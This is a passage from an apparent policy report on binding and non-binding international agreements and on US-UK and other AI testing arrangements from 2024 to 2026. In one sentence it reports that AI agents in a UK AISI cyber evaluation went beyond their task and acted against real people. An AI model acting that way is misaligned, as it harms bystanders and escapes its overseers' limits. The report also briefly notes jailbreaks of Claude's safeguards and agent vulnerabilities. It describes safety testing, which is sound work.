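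Whichever source of authority it uses, an American agency must consult the State Department and get its approval before negotiating or concluding a binding agreement. It doesn't need this approval for a non-binding instrument, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog agency. This difference may matter more to a testing body such as CAISI than any point of constitutional law. CAISI can conclude a non-binding memorandum with a foreign counterpart without the State Department's formal approval, which saves time, but the memorandum then has less US government backing.

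### The duty to report non-binding texts

Until recently, the State Department also did not have to report a non-binding memorandum to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required it to send Congress the binding agreements that presidents had concluded without the Senate, and presidents increasingly turned to non-binding ones. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 brought "qualifying non-binding instruments" under the Act. A text qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. In April 2025, the senior minority member of the Senate committee made such a request for the arrangements under which El Salvador detains people removed from the United States, and the State Department supplied the diplomatic notes.

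The State Department must report qualifying texts to Congress monthly and publish them within 120 days after they take effect, with some exceptions such as classified material. It must also identify the legal authority for each text and any new law needed to carry it out. In practice, the threshold for qualifying can be low. One monthly list, *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026), includes a joint fact sheet from a ministerial meeting with Australia. The department has also treated a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI as a qualifying instrument.

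The Act does not cover non-binding texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. A memorandum on model testing with CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, would therefore probably reach Congress and the public, while a similar text with an intelligence agency might not. The choice of American signatory thus matters to a middle power that wants its own parliament to see the arrangement.

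Compliance has been patchy. Of the 311 texts that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 were late. GAO found that 25 percent of non-binding instruments were late, compared with 30 percent of binding agreements. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counts 88 of the 311 as non-binding and argues that reporting has become worse since. The publisher of Lawfare, where his article appeared, has sued the department over missing and late texts, and a federal court let the case go ahead in August 2026. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that even punctual reporting is a poor substitute for the consent of Congress. This matters to the partner government too, because Congress has little reason to defend an agreement later if it was only sent the text.

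### Procedure in China and the UK

Under China's 1990 treaty-procedure law, an agreement's importance determines who approves it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent core of the legislature, decides whether to ratify major political treaties and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves other significant agreements. A ministry can conclude agreements within its own remit but must take important questions to the State Council. The same procedures apply when China ends an agreement. Because the Communist Party leadership directs all of these bodies, a foreign partner should not count on one of them to stop another from withdrawing, even though the procedures restrain the executive more on paper than American practice does.

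In the UK, ministers negotiate and sign treaties without Parliament's permission. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 then requires them to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. The House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by voting against it repeatedly, but ministers can override an objection from the House of Lords. The Act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, and it does not cover memoranda or treaties that enter into force on signature alone. Ministers can usually withdraw from a treaty without Parliament's permission too, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that they needed an Act of Parliament to begin leaving the EU because leaving would change domestic law.

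A safety memorandum between London and Washington thus faces a statutory reporting duty on the American side that has no British equivalent.

### Ending a binding agreement

A treaty ends as its text provides or when the parties agree to end it. If the text has no exit clause, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. If one party to a bilateral treaty violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose (a material breach), the other may suspend or end the treaty.

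A government might also claim that AI had changed so much since signature that the agreement no longer applied. The Convention allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The International Court of Justice has read these conditions strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty with Slovakia on Danube dams, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen. Negotiators on AI expect rapid progress, so the argument would probably fail. The two sides should write a review date into the text.

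### Why a treaty does not compel a developer

International agreements create obligations for the states that conclude them. If the United States promised Japan access to unreleased models and OpenAI refused to supply one, the United States might have breached the agreement even though OpenAI had broken no law. Japan could complain to Washington but could not sue the company.

American courts enforce a treaty directly only when it is "self-executing", meaning it takes effect as domestic law without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice, although a treaty obliged the United States to comply with it, because Congress had never turned that obligation into domestic law. In the UK no treaty changes domestic law without legislation.

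Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. American negotiators know this, so they will resist promising that models will be delivered and prefer promising to try. Only a statute, a regulation or licence condition under an existing statute, or a contract it has signed can compel a company to act. The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its models in June 2026 were regulatory.

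A partner can use the Case-Zablocki Act to test a draft, because the American side will have to state whether it expects to need new legal authority to carry out the text. The standard answer on the State Department's monthly list is no. If American officials intend to give that answer about a clause on access to models, the partner should ask which existing power would oblige a company to cooperate. Often there will be none, and the partner will then know that access depends on the company's goodwill.

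### The case for and against soft texts

The durations in this comparison of the American forms are rough, since politics affects them more than procedure.

| | Senate treaty | Congressional-executive agreement | Sole executive agreement | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often years | Months to years, less if a statute already gives authority | Weeks to months, with State Department clearance | Days to months, with no formal clearance |
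| Durability | Notice period; Congress can try to restrict exit | Notice period; implementing law survives until repeal | Notice period, if the text has one | Either side can usually stop at once |
| Secrecy | Very little | Very little | Congress receives the text; classified texts stay unpublished | Congress receives significant texts; defence and intelligence texts are exempt |
| Remedies | Suspension or termination; a tribunal if the text provides one | The same | The same | Protest, or an end to cooperation |
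| Power over companies | Only if self-executing or backed by statute | Strong if the statute imposes duties on them | Existing executive powers only | Existing executive powers only |

Governments sign many agreements that they could legally ignore. Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that they do so because informal agreements are quick to conclude, easy to renegotiate and less public, which helps governments avoid a ratification fight. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal added in 2000 that soft law suits subjects on which governments are uncertain, because they can learn the consequences of a commitment before making it legally binding. Both arguments apply to AI testing. A protocol for measuring whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack may be out of date within a few months, and testers can replace an annex to a memorandum by exchanging emails.

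Non-binding agreements can also contain more demanding commitments. Kal Raustiala has argued that legal force and depth of commitment often trade off, because governments promise less when they expect to be held to the text. For example, a memorandum may state that one institute will send the other its raw test results, whereas lawyers drafting a treaty might reduce this to cooperation "as appropriate".

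The main objection to non-binding instruments is that, as Hollis notes, a government can usually end one immediately and faces no legal sanction for ignoring it, though political pressure often keeps governments in line. His most prominent example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. President Trump abandoned it in May 2018 and did not have to give notice, because the deal did not bind the United States.

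The United States has also withdrawn from binding agreements. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, six months after giving notice, although the Senate had approved that treaty by a large majority. Its second withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took a year. These cases suggest that a binding agreement gives a partner time and a legal ground for complaint, but little assurance that it will last. That time is useful in AI, where several generations of models may appear in a year. A testing body with 12 months' notice can train staff, sign its own contracts with developers and find other partners.

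### Which form for which provision

A provision needs a binding form when the government that made the promise will want to break it just when the other government needs it kept. If both governments gain from continuing to comply, a memorandum is usually enough, and it is the better choice where the technical content changes quickly.

Provisions for exchanging test methods and running joint evaluations belong in a memorandum between testing bodies. If the results are classified, the two governments also need a binding agreement on protecting classified information, which the United States can conclude on the president's authority alone.

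A government that wants pre-release access mainly needs a contract with the developer, plus some protection against Washington blocking the transfer. A general exception in the export regulations would give better protection than a statement of support in a memorandum, because companies and licensing officials must follow the regulations. If Washington will not write one, the duty to give notice before blocking access should at least be binding.

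Incident notification is the strongest candidate for a short binding agreement, because a government is most tempted to keep quiet when an incident is embarrassing or reveals a vulnerability that its own intelligence services would like to use. The duty to warn and the deadline should be binding, while the list of reportable incidents can go in an annex that officials update. If the duty covers only what the US government already knows, a sole executive agreement should be enough. Requiring companies to report incidents to their government would take domestic law.

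Safeguards on exported chips and models work best as licence conditions, since these bind the exporter directly. The agreement between governments should set how much notice each side gives before changing those conditions. A middle power about to pay for a data centre has good reason to want that promise to be binding, since it cannot get its money back if the terms change the following year.

Mutual recognition has to be binding, and probably needs a US statute, because it changes which tests satisfy domestic law. As long as the United States requires no tests before release, a partner's certificate would have little to replace, so a memorandum on common protocols is the sensible first step.

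It is harder to choose an instrument for commitments to human control. A treaty would be the most solemn option, but outsiders can hardly observe whether a human makes a given decision, and neither superpower is likely to let a court investigate. An understanding between leaders would therefore be little harder to enforce than a treaty. Washington and Beijing each reported such an understanding on nuclear weapons in their own accounts of a 2024 meeting. This approach also avoids the risk that the US Senate rejects a treaty, which would leave the commitment weaker than if the treaty had never been submitted.

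## What the agreements between the US and the UK delivered, 2024 to 2026

Britain and the United States provide the fullest record of what memoranda can achieve for AI testing. The two governments signed a non-binding memorandum for their testing institutes in April 2024, and a second non-binding one in September 2025 as part of a wider technology deal. Since 2024 UK AISI has tested many of the leading American models before release, but it missed an important one in September 2026. That month the White House reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test first, and neither memorandum gave Britain a right to object.

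### The institutes' memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed the first memorandum on 1 April 2024. Under it, the two institutes aimed to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, work together on research and explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, and intended to share information across all their work as far as national law and their contracts allowed. The contract exception matters because a developer that gives an institute access to an unreleased model can restrict whom the institute tells about it.

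The governments did not promise each other access to unreleased models, but UK AISI was already getting access to some directly from developers. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart under the memorandum. The American institute did not sign its own testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI until August, so in those first months the memorandum mainly helped the United States.

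In late 2024 the two institutes went further than the memorandum had proposed and tested two unreleased models. These were an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October, and o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in December. Each institute ran its own tests of both models on biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development, and checked how well Claude's safeguards held up. The institutes then published joint reports.

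The cyber results show why a second tester is useful. On the American institute's 40 challenges, the new Claude solved 32.5 percent and the best comparison model 35 percent, a difference of one challenge. On the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, Claude solved 36 percent and the best comparison model 29 percent, a fairly clear advance that the American figures alone would have missed. OpenAI's o1 did better on the American challenges, solving 45 percent, including three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved. The most worrying finding was that publicly known techniques got round Claude's built-in protections in most cases.

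The institutes published their results on Claude about four weeks after its release and their results on o1 about two weeks after its release. They warned that the findings were preliminary because time had been short. Neither institute had the power to delay a release. In November 2024 they also led a joint test, with Singapore, of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1. This test met the memorandum's only measurable pledge.

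The work continued under President Trump. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025), an analysis for the trade association BritishAmerican Business, notes that CAISI and UK AISI have conducted joint red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These repairs are probably the clearest safety benefit from the period, although each institute dealt with OpenAI directly and might have found the same faults without the other.

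### One clause in the Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed a much broader agreement at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* covers AI, nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology. Its AI section lists eight areas of work, including joint research programmes, a partnership on AI for space, the promotion of American and British AI exports and, last, the testing institutes.

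In that final item, the governments intend to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They name three kinds of work: developing best practice in measurement and standards for AI models, improving understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchanging staff. They do not mention joint tests, pre-release access, incident notification or the general information sharing that the institutes had planned in 2024. The word "safety" appears once in the memorandum, in the passage on nuclear energy. Only the work on advanced models comes close to a safety provision, and either institute could neglect it for a year without departing from the text.

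The clause had some political value because, by signing it, the Trump administration adopted a partnership that had begun under President Biden. The governments also stated that the deal would not alter their existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum presumably remained in place.

Lentini and Adam comment on 27 commitments in the deal. They welcome the eighth, the clause on the institutes, because it gives British firms a chance to contribute to global AI safety frameworks. But they criticise the deal as a whole because nobody can enforce the commitments, the governments set no clear timelines or measurable targets for each one, and much of the language is too broad to guide anyone who has to carry it out. All of these criticisms apply to the clause on the institutes. The two governments have exchanged some implementation guides, according to Lentini and Adam, who want them made public.

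The nuclear part shows that the negotiators could be specific when they chose to. It sets targets of two years for reviewing a reactor design and one year for licensing a site, and it gives the end of 2028 as the date for full independence from Russian nuclear fuel. An equally specific AI clause might have set a yearly number of joint evaluations or a date for the first staff exchange.

The closing provisions weaken the AI clause further. The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either can end it by written notice, effective on an agreed date or, failing agreement, 180 days after the notice. Under Section III, the memorandum also "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade deal the two governments reached in May 2025. The memorandum does not define substantive progress or name anyone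 to judge it, so each government is free to decide that the other has fallen short.

This wording also undermines the deal's timetable. The six-month deadline for a ministerial working group to meet runs from the date the memorandum becomes operative, although Lentini and Adam expected the group to meet by mid-March 2026, about six months after signature. If Washington held that Britain had not yet met the condition in Section III, the six months had not begun.

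### The pause of December 2025

The United States used the condition within three months. In December 2025 the Financial Times and other newspapers reported that it had suspended work under the deal because Britain had made too little progress on trade. American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods. The press also mentioned Britain's online safety law and its digital services tax, a 2 percent levy on the British revenues of large online companies. A month earlier, Lentini and Adam had recommended that Britain reconsider the tax.

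None of these complaints concerned the testing of AI models. The United States used issue linkage against a middle power, seeking trade concessions by holding up a technology deal that Britain wanted. The 180-day notice period did not protect Britain because it applies only to discontinuing the memorandum. The United States only had to treat the condition for starting work as unmet, and the text requires no notice for that.

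Work restarted in February 2026, beginning with nuclear energy, while the AI part was reportedly still stalled. Nuclear work may have restarted first because the two countries' nuclear regulators had renewed their own memorandum in September 2025 and had targets with deadlines, whereas the AI clause gave nobody a specific task. Commercial interest in reactors may explain the order equally well.

The pause seems to have done little harm to AI testing. UK AISI and CAISI still produced their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the American centre, by then renamed, as a partner in the institute's testing research. The scientists already had a working arrangement, so they did not need ministers to revive the deal. Other middle powers have good reason to put testing arrangements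 in a separate memorandum, where they are safer than in a package that a dispute about food standards can stop.

### The dispute over access in 2026

British testers had good access in the first half of 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Early testing taught the institute about the models' risks, but it did not keep the models available to British users when US export controls took effect that month. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, explained in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the US Commerce Department had imposed the controls in a private letter to Anthropic, and that some of the letter's details remained secret.

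UK AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time that the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed until that week.

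Anthropic's reasons are less certain. The company said at launch that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked it to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times. A month later, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that a request from Washington had led Anthropic to stop the British review. LBC relied on a report in the Telegraph, and neither side has admitted it.

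In the same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as both de Zoete and a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed. De Zoete added that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry.

On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction, a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic not give their newest models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official, speaking anonymously, defended the request by saying that these were American companies and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. If that is right, either American agencies had finished with Astra before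 the British test, or OpenAI had not followed the policy. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation before it published.

The official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models. This reasoning has some merit, because a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional holder is another place it could be stolen from. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones and also need time to prepare. If a company releases a model as soon as the American review ends, British testers get no time with it before the release.

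UK AISI could not have made full use of its access that month in any case, because it paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations went beyond their task and acted against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, after the institute had tightened controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. The institute's own pause therefore caused part of the gap in British testing in September, but it does not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which no foreign organisation received.

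The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed in a speech at Imperial College London that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

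Narayan confirmed less than the headlines suggested. He named a Google model, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that Britain had worked to "retain" its access, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of it. He did not list every model being tested, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit nevertheless describes the outcome as the reversal of an American policy requiring prior White House approval. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that testing would go ahead.

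Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the United States restored access after 17 days. Those 17 days run from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, so they measure how long the restriction was public knowledge rather than how long it lasted. By 11 October, UK AISI had already gone 40 days without Mythos 5.1, unless Anthropic had quietly supplied it.

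Access to OpenAI's models, at least, has continued since. On 1 December UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved "Zero Energy", a simulated attack on a fictional company's network and the hardest such test the institute had built. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test had taken five months to design, build and secure. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

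The British testing led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to urge organisations to disconnect any system that does not need the internet, and to warn that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. This advice came about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, even though the testers had started early. Early access is more useful if the institute can also warn defenders before release, but a developer may want its contract to limit such warnings.

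### How much the agreements contributed

UK AISI's access to models has not tracked the status of the agreements. The institute tested an unreleased Claude model before its American counterpart had any testing agreement with Anthropic. It received Mythos and Fable in a year when the AI part of the Technology Prosperity Deal had reportedly stalled. In September 2026, it received OpenAI's new model but not Anthropic's. The same two memoranda formally covered the institute in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

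The AI Security Institute's ties with companies explain much more. It receives models under voluntary agreements and has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, it has no legal power to make companies share anything. Companies have reason to keep cooperating, because the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its open-source testing software, Inspect. The institute is also careful not to look like a regulator. When it published its views on best practice in October 2026, it stressed that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. That probably helps keep their goodwill, but it also leaves them free to ignore the institute's advice.

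UK AISI's skill was not enough when the US government objected. The White House reportedly asked developers to keep the institute waiting, even though Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating powerful models. Diplomacy seems to have restored American consent in October. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan credited weeks of work with the US government and the developers, including a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the UN General Assembly. The memoranda may also have helped. Narayan spoke of a long-standing relationship with the United States built on trust, and British officials could have reminded the Americans that their administration had signed a clause on understanding the most advanced models. However, public accounts of the reversal do not show anyone relying on that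 clause.

The memoranda probably mattered most for cooperation between the two institutes. They gave officials a recognised basis for sharing results and comparing methods, and the different cyber scores for Claude in 2024 show that this was useful. Most of this benefit came from the 2024 memorandum, and it is hard to name any test that took place because of the Technology Prosperity Deal.

Losing early access would hurt Britain, but the institute could still test open-weight models. It has found that the leading ones perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that was six to ten months through most of 2025. With open models alone, British testers could study comparable cyber abilities roughly half a year late, and they would learn little about the faults of the closed American models that British companies use.

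Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute put more effort into work that does not depend on early access, such as ways to verify AI systems and trace what agents do, and support for British firms that test AI. The institute would then lose less if the US government cut off that access. But only the US government could promise to give notice before blocking British testing, and neither memorandum includes that promise.

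## Putting safety terms into US technology and chip deals

The technology deals that Japan and South Korea signed with the United States in October 2025 each include a clause, similar to Britain's, linking the country's AI safety institute with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sweden and India got no such clause in 2026. The United States set much stricter terms in the Gulf and can enforce them, but these terms are in export licences and are meant to keep American chips away from China.

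### What Washington wants from the deals

The United States wants other countries to use American AI, but it also wants to keep the technology behind that AI from hostile actors. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up exports of the "American AI stack", which ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, describes as everything from chips and servers to foundation models, cybersecurity and finished applications (ISAS, 2026). In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, described the strategy as building the best technology, securing the supply chains behind it and making "American-led systems" the "global default".

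Helberg said in June 2026 that the future of AI will be "determined by who builds first and builds the most capacity", and he contrasted this with regulating first (South Asian Herald, 2026).

A safety term is most likely to be accepted in these talks if it serves one of the American aims. Negotiators can present joint testing as a way to give foreign hospitals and banks a reason to trust American models. A clause on guarding model weights serves the American aim of preventing theft. A right to hold up a release until foreign testers finish serves neither aim, and it would delay sales.

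### What Japan, South Korea, Sweden and India signed

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, signed the Japanese deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025 with Onoda Kimi, Japan's science and technology minister. The South Korean deal followed that week. Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the Swedish deal in Helsingborg on 22 May 2026 (Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Sweden and United States agree bilateral technology cooperation*, 2026). India's February 2026 text is a joint statement on AI and is not part of the Technology Prosperity Deal series.

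The quotations in the table come from the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the White House's *Technology Prosperity Deal Between the United States and Sweden* (2026) and the Indian statement reproduced in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). The South Korean row relies on summaries from Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* and, for legal force, Hoodline (2025).

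| Partner | Evaluation | Standards | Security | Incident notification | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | "improving understanding of both advanced AI models and sector-specific applications"; no joint tests | "best practices in metrology for AI and industry standards development" | "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" | Empty | Not binding; 180 days' notice if the two sides agree no other date |
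| South Korea | Empty in the summaries | Joint work on measurement and standards between the two institutes | Enforcement of compute protection; shared research security | Empty in the summaries | Not binding; ends by written notice |
| Sweden | Empty | Telecommunications and quantum technology only | "information exchange on threats, cases, risk assessments, mitigation efforts" | Empty for AI incidents | Not binding; 180 days' notice |
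| India | Empty | Empty | "secure and trusted AI ecosystems", with no measures attached | Empty | Joint statement of aims; no exit clause |

No government obtained a term on incident notification or pre-release access. Japan came closest to obtaining one on evaluation. A joint test of a frontier model would fit under "improving understanding" of advanced models, but neither institute has to propose one, and the stated purpose of the work is "to drive continued AI adoption". The two governments also speak of "refocusing" the partnership between their institutes. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) mentions this refocusing alongside stronger technology protections, right after saying that coordinated AI exports will advance American interests. A Japanese tester who wants to study loss of control could fairly conclude that the Americans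 had other priorities.

Two other passages in the Japanese text may be more useful than the clause on institutes. In the first, the governments say they want to understand each other's guidelines for developing and adopting AI, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable". Officials could use this to agree on common test protocols, but American officials could also use it to ask Japan to loosen its guidelines, since the same list commits both sides to "pro-innovation" policy. In the second, the governments mention safeguarding children's digital wellbeing. They name no other harm to AI users, and the item meant to carry out this aim is about education and preparing children for work.

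Unlike the British deal, the Japanese and Swedish texts took effect on signature, with no condition about progress on trade. American officials can still let the work lapse, but they can't claim that it was never due to start.

Sweden's memorandum has no clause on testing institutes, perhaps because the European Commission, rather than a Swedish body, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The closest equivalent is a dialogue on research security, in which the two governments intend to exchange information on threats and on cases involving spies and risky research partners. The same officials could also discuss a model's unsafe behaviour, but the memorandum does not authorise the transfer of classified, controlled or proprietary information, so sharing test results on an unreleased model would need a separate agreement.

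The Swedish negotiators protected the EU's freedom to regulate. Cooperation must fit within "current and future" EU law and is without prejudice to either side's regulatory processes. Any middle power that may want to pass its own AI law could ask for the same wording, and the United States would give up almost nothing by agreeing. Sweden also gets a joint committee to implement the memorandum. South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group for theirs, covering subjects that include AI and research security, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). Such bodies can add a testing project without renegotiating the text that ministers signed.

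India accepted language in its statement with the United States that could make safety rules harder to adopt. The two governments want to leave behind the "paralysis of fear" and say a significant risk to the free world is "not the advancement of AI, but the failure to lead it". They also "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that advance innovation and investment. The word "test" refers to companies' freedom to test and deploy their products quickly. If India later required independent tests before release, an American trade official could quote the statement against it. India could reply that testing builds the "secure and trusted" systems mentioned in the same passage, and the statement would not settle the argument.

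In return, the governments intend to cooperate on access to computing power and AI processors. ISAS notes that Washington considers India indispensable for its engineers, data and enormous market. That should have given India some leverage to ask for more, though it is unclear whether its negotiators wanted safety terms.

Partners can edit this language. In June 2026, 35 economies signed a statement with the same structure as the Indian text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The new statement drops the phrase "paralysis of fear" and replaces the pledge to adopt certain regulatory regimes with "support" for policies that advance innovation. It adds workers, citizens and communities to the builders and startups that regulation should empower, and it mentions fair competition. Evidently, either someone objected to the Indian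 wording or Washington expected objections. The statement still doesn't mention testing models for danger, however, so the changes show only that minor parts of American drafts are negotiable.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica has many members, but its texts increasingly set the terms of Washington's talks with each of them. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. They spoke of economic security and of promoting "the adoption of trusted technology", according to the text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The State Department described the purpose as reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it as a threat.

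Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the UK, India, the UAE, Qatar, the EU and several European states among the members in June 2026. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the grouping is unfocused, US-centred and non-binding, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed body of its kind.

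In November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to VOA (2026). Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Financial Times reporting cited in UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*.

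The signatories want to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology covers the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need and whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would bring a military, intelligence or economic advantage, according to the declaration as quoted in The National. Critical infrastructure means ports, transport, communications, energy and computer networks. They also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI deployment, supply chains and security.

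These are security provisions, though some would also serve safety, since "software" and "knowledge" could easily include the weights of a dangerous model. But the reported terms do not cover how a model behaves, who tests it or who is told about its failures. The declaration could protect a power station from a foreign hacker and still leave it exposed to an AI agent that its own operator had installed.

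The omission is more striking because Washington was discussing AI safety warnings with Beijing, a rival, at the time. VOA reports that days before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work on warning each other about AI safety problems and sharing test methods. No ally had obtained this kind of notification in its technology deal, and one could reasonably ask to be told whatever Beijing is told.

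A middle power in bilateral talks has reason to read Pax Silica's texts closely because Washington reuses them. The Indian statement, for example, invokes the founding declaration's principles. Members also need to know which other commitments Washington would consider incompatible, given the draft State Department letter on rival initiatives. Pax Silica's working groups are its most useful part because they bring the right officials together. The group on AI deployment could ask what test results a buyer should see before installing an American model in a hospital, which is both a safety and an export question. Two members could then put the answer into their own memorandum without waiting for the others.

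### The Gulf deals, from partnership to licence

The Gulf states got far more American hardware than other middle powers because they accepted far more control over it. The pattern began with a company deal in 2024, when Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. Washington was worried about G42's links to China, and the firm's promise to divest from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei cleared the way for the investment, according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. G42 also promised American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board.

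Microsoft announced at the time that the investment was backed by a binding assurance agreement, which the two companies had developed in consultation with both governments. The agreement covered security and the responsible development of AI, which makes it the closest thing in the Gulf to a text with safety duties. However, few of its terms are public, and the duties fall on the companies, so neither government has promised the other anything under it.

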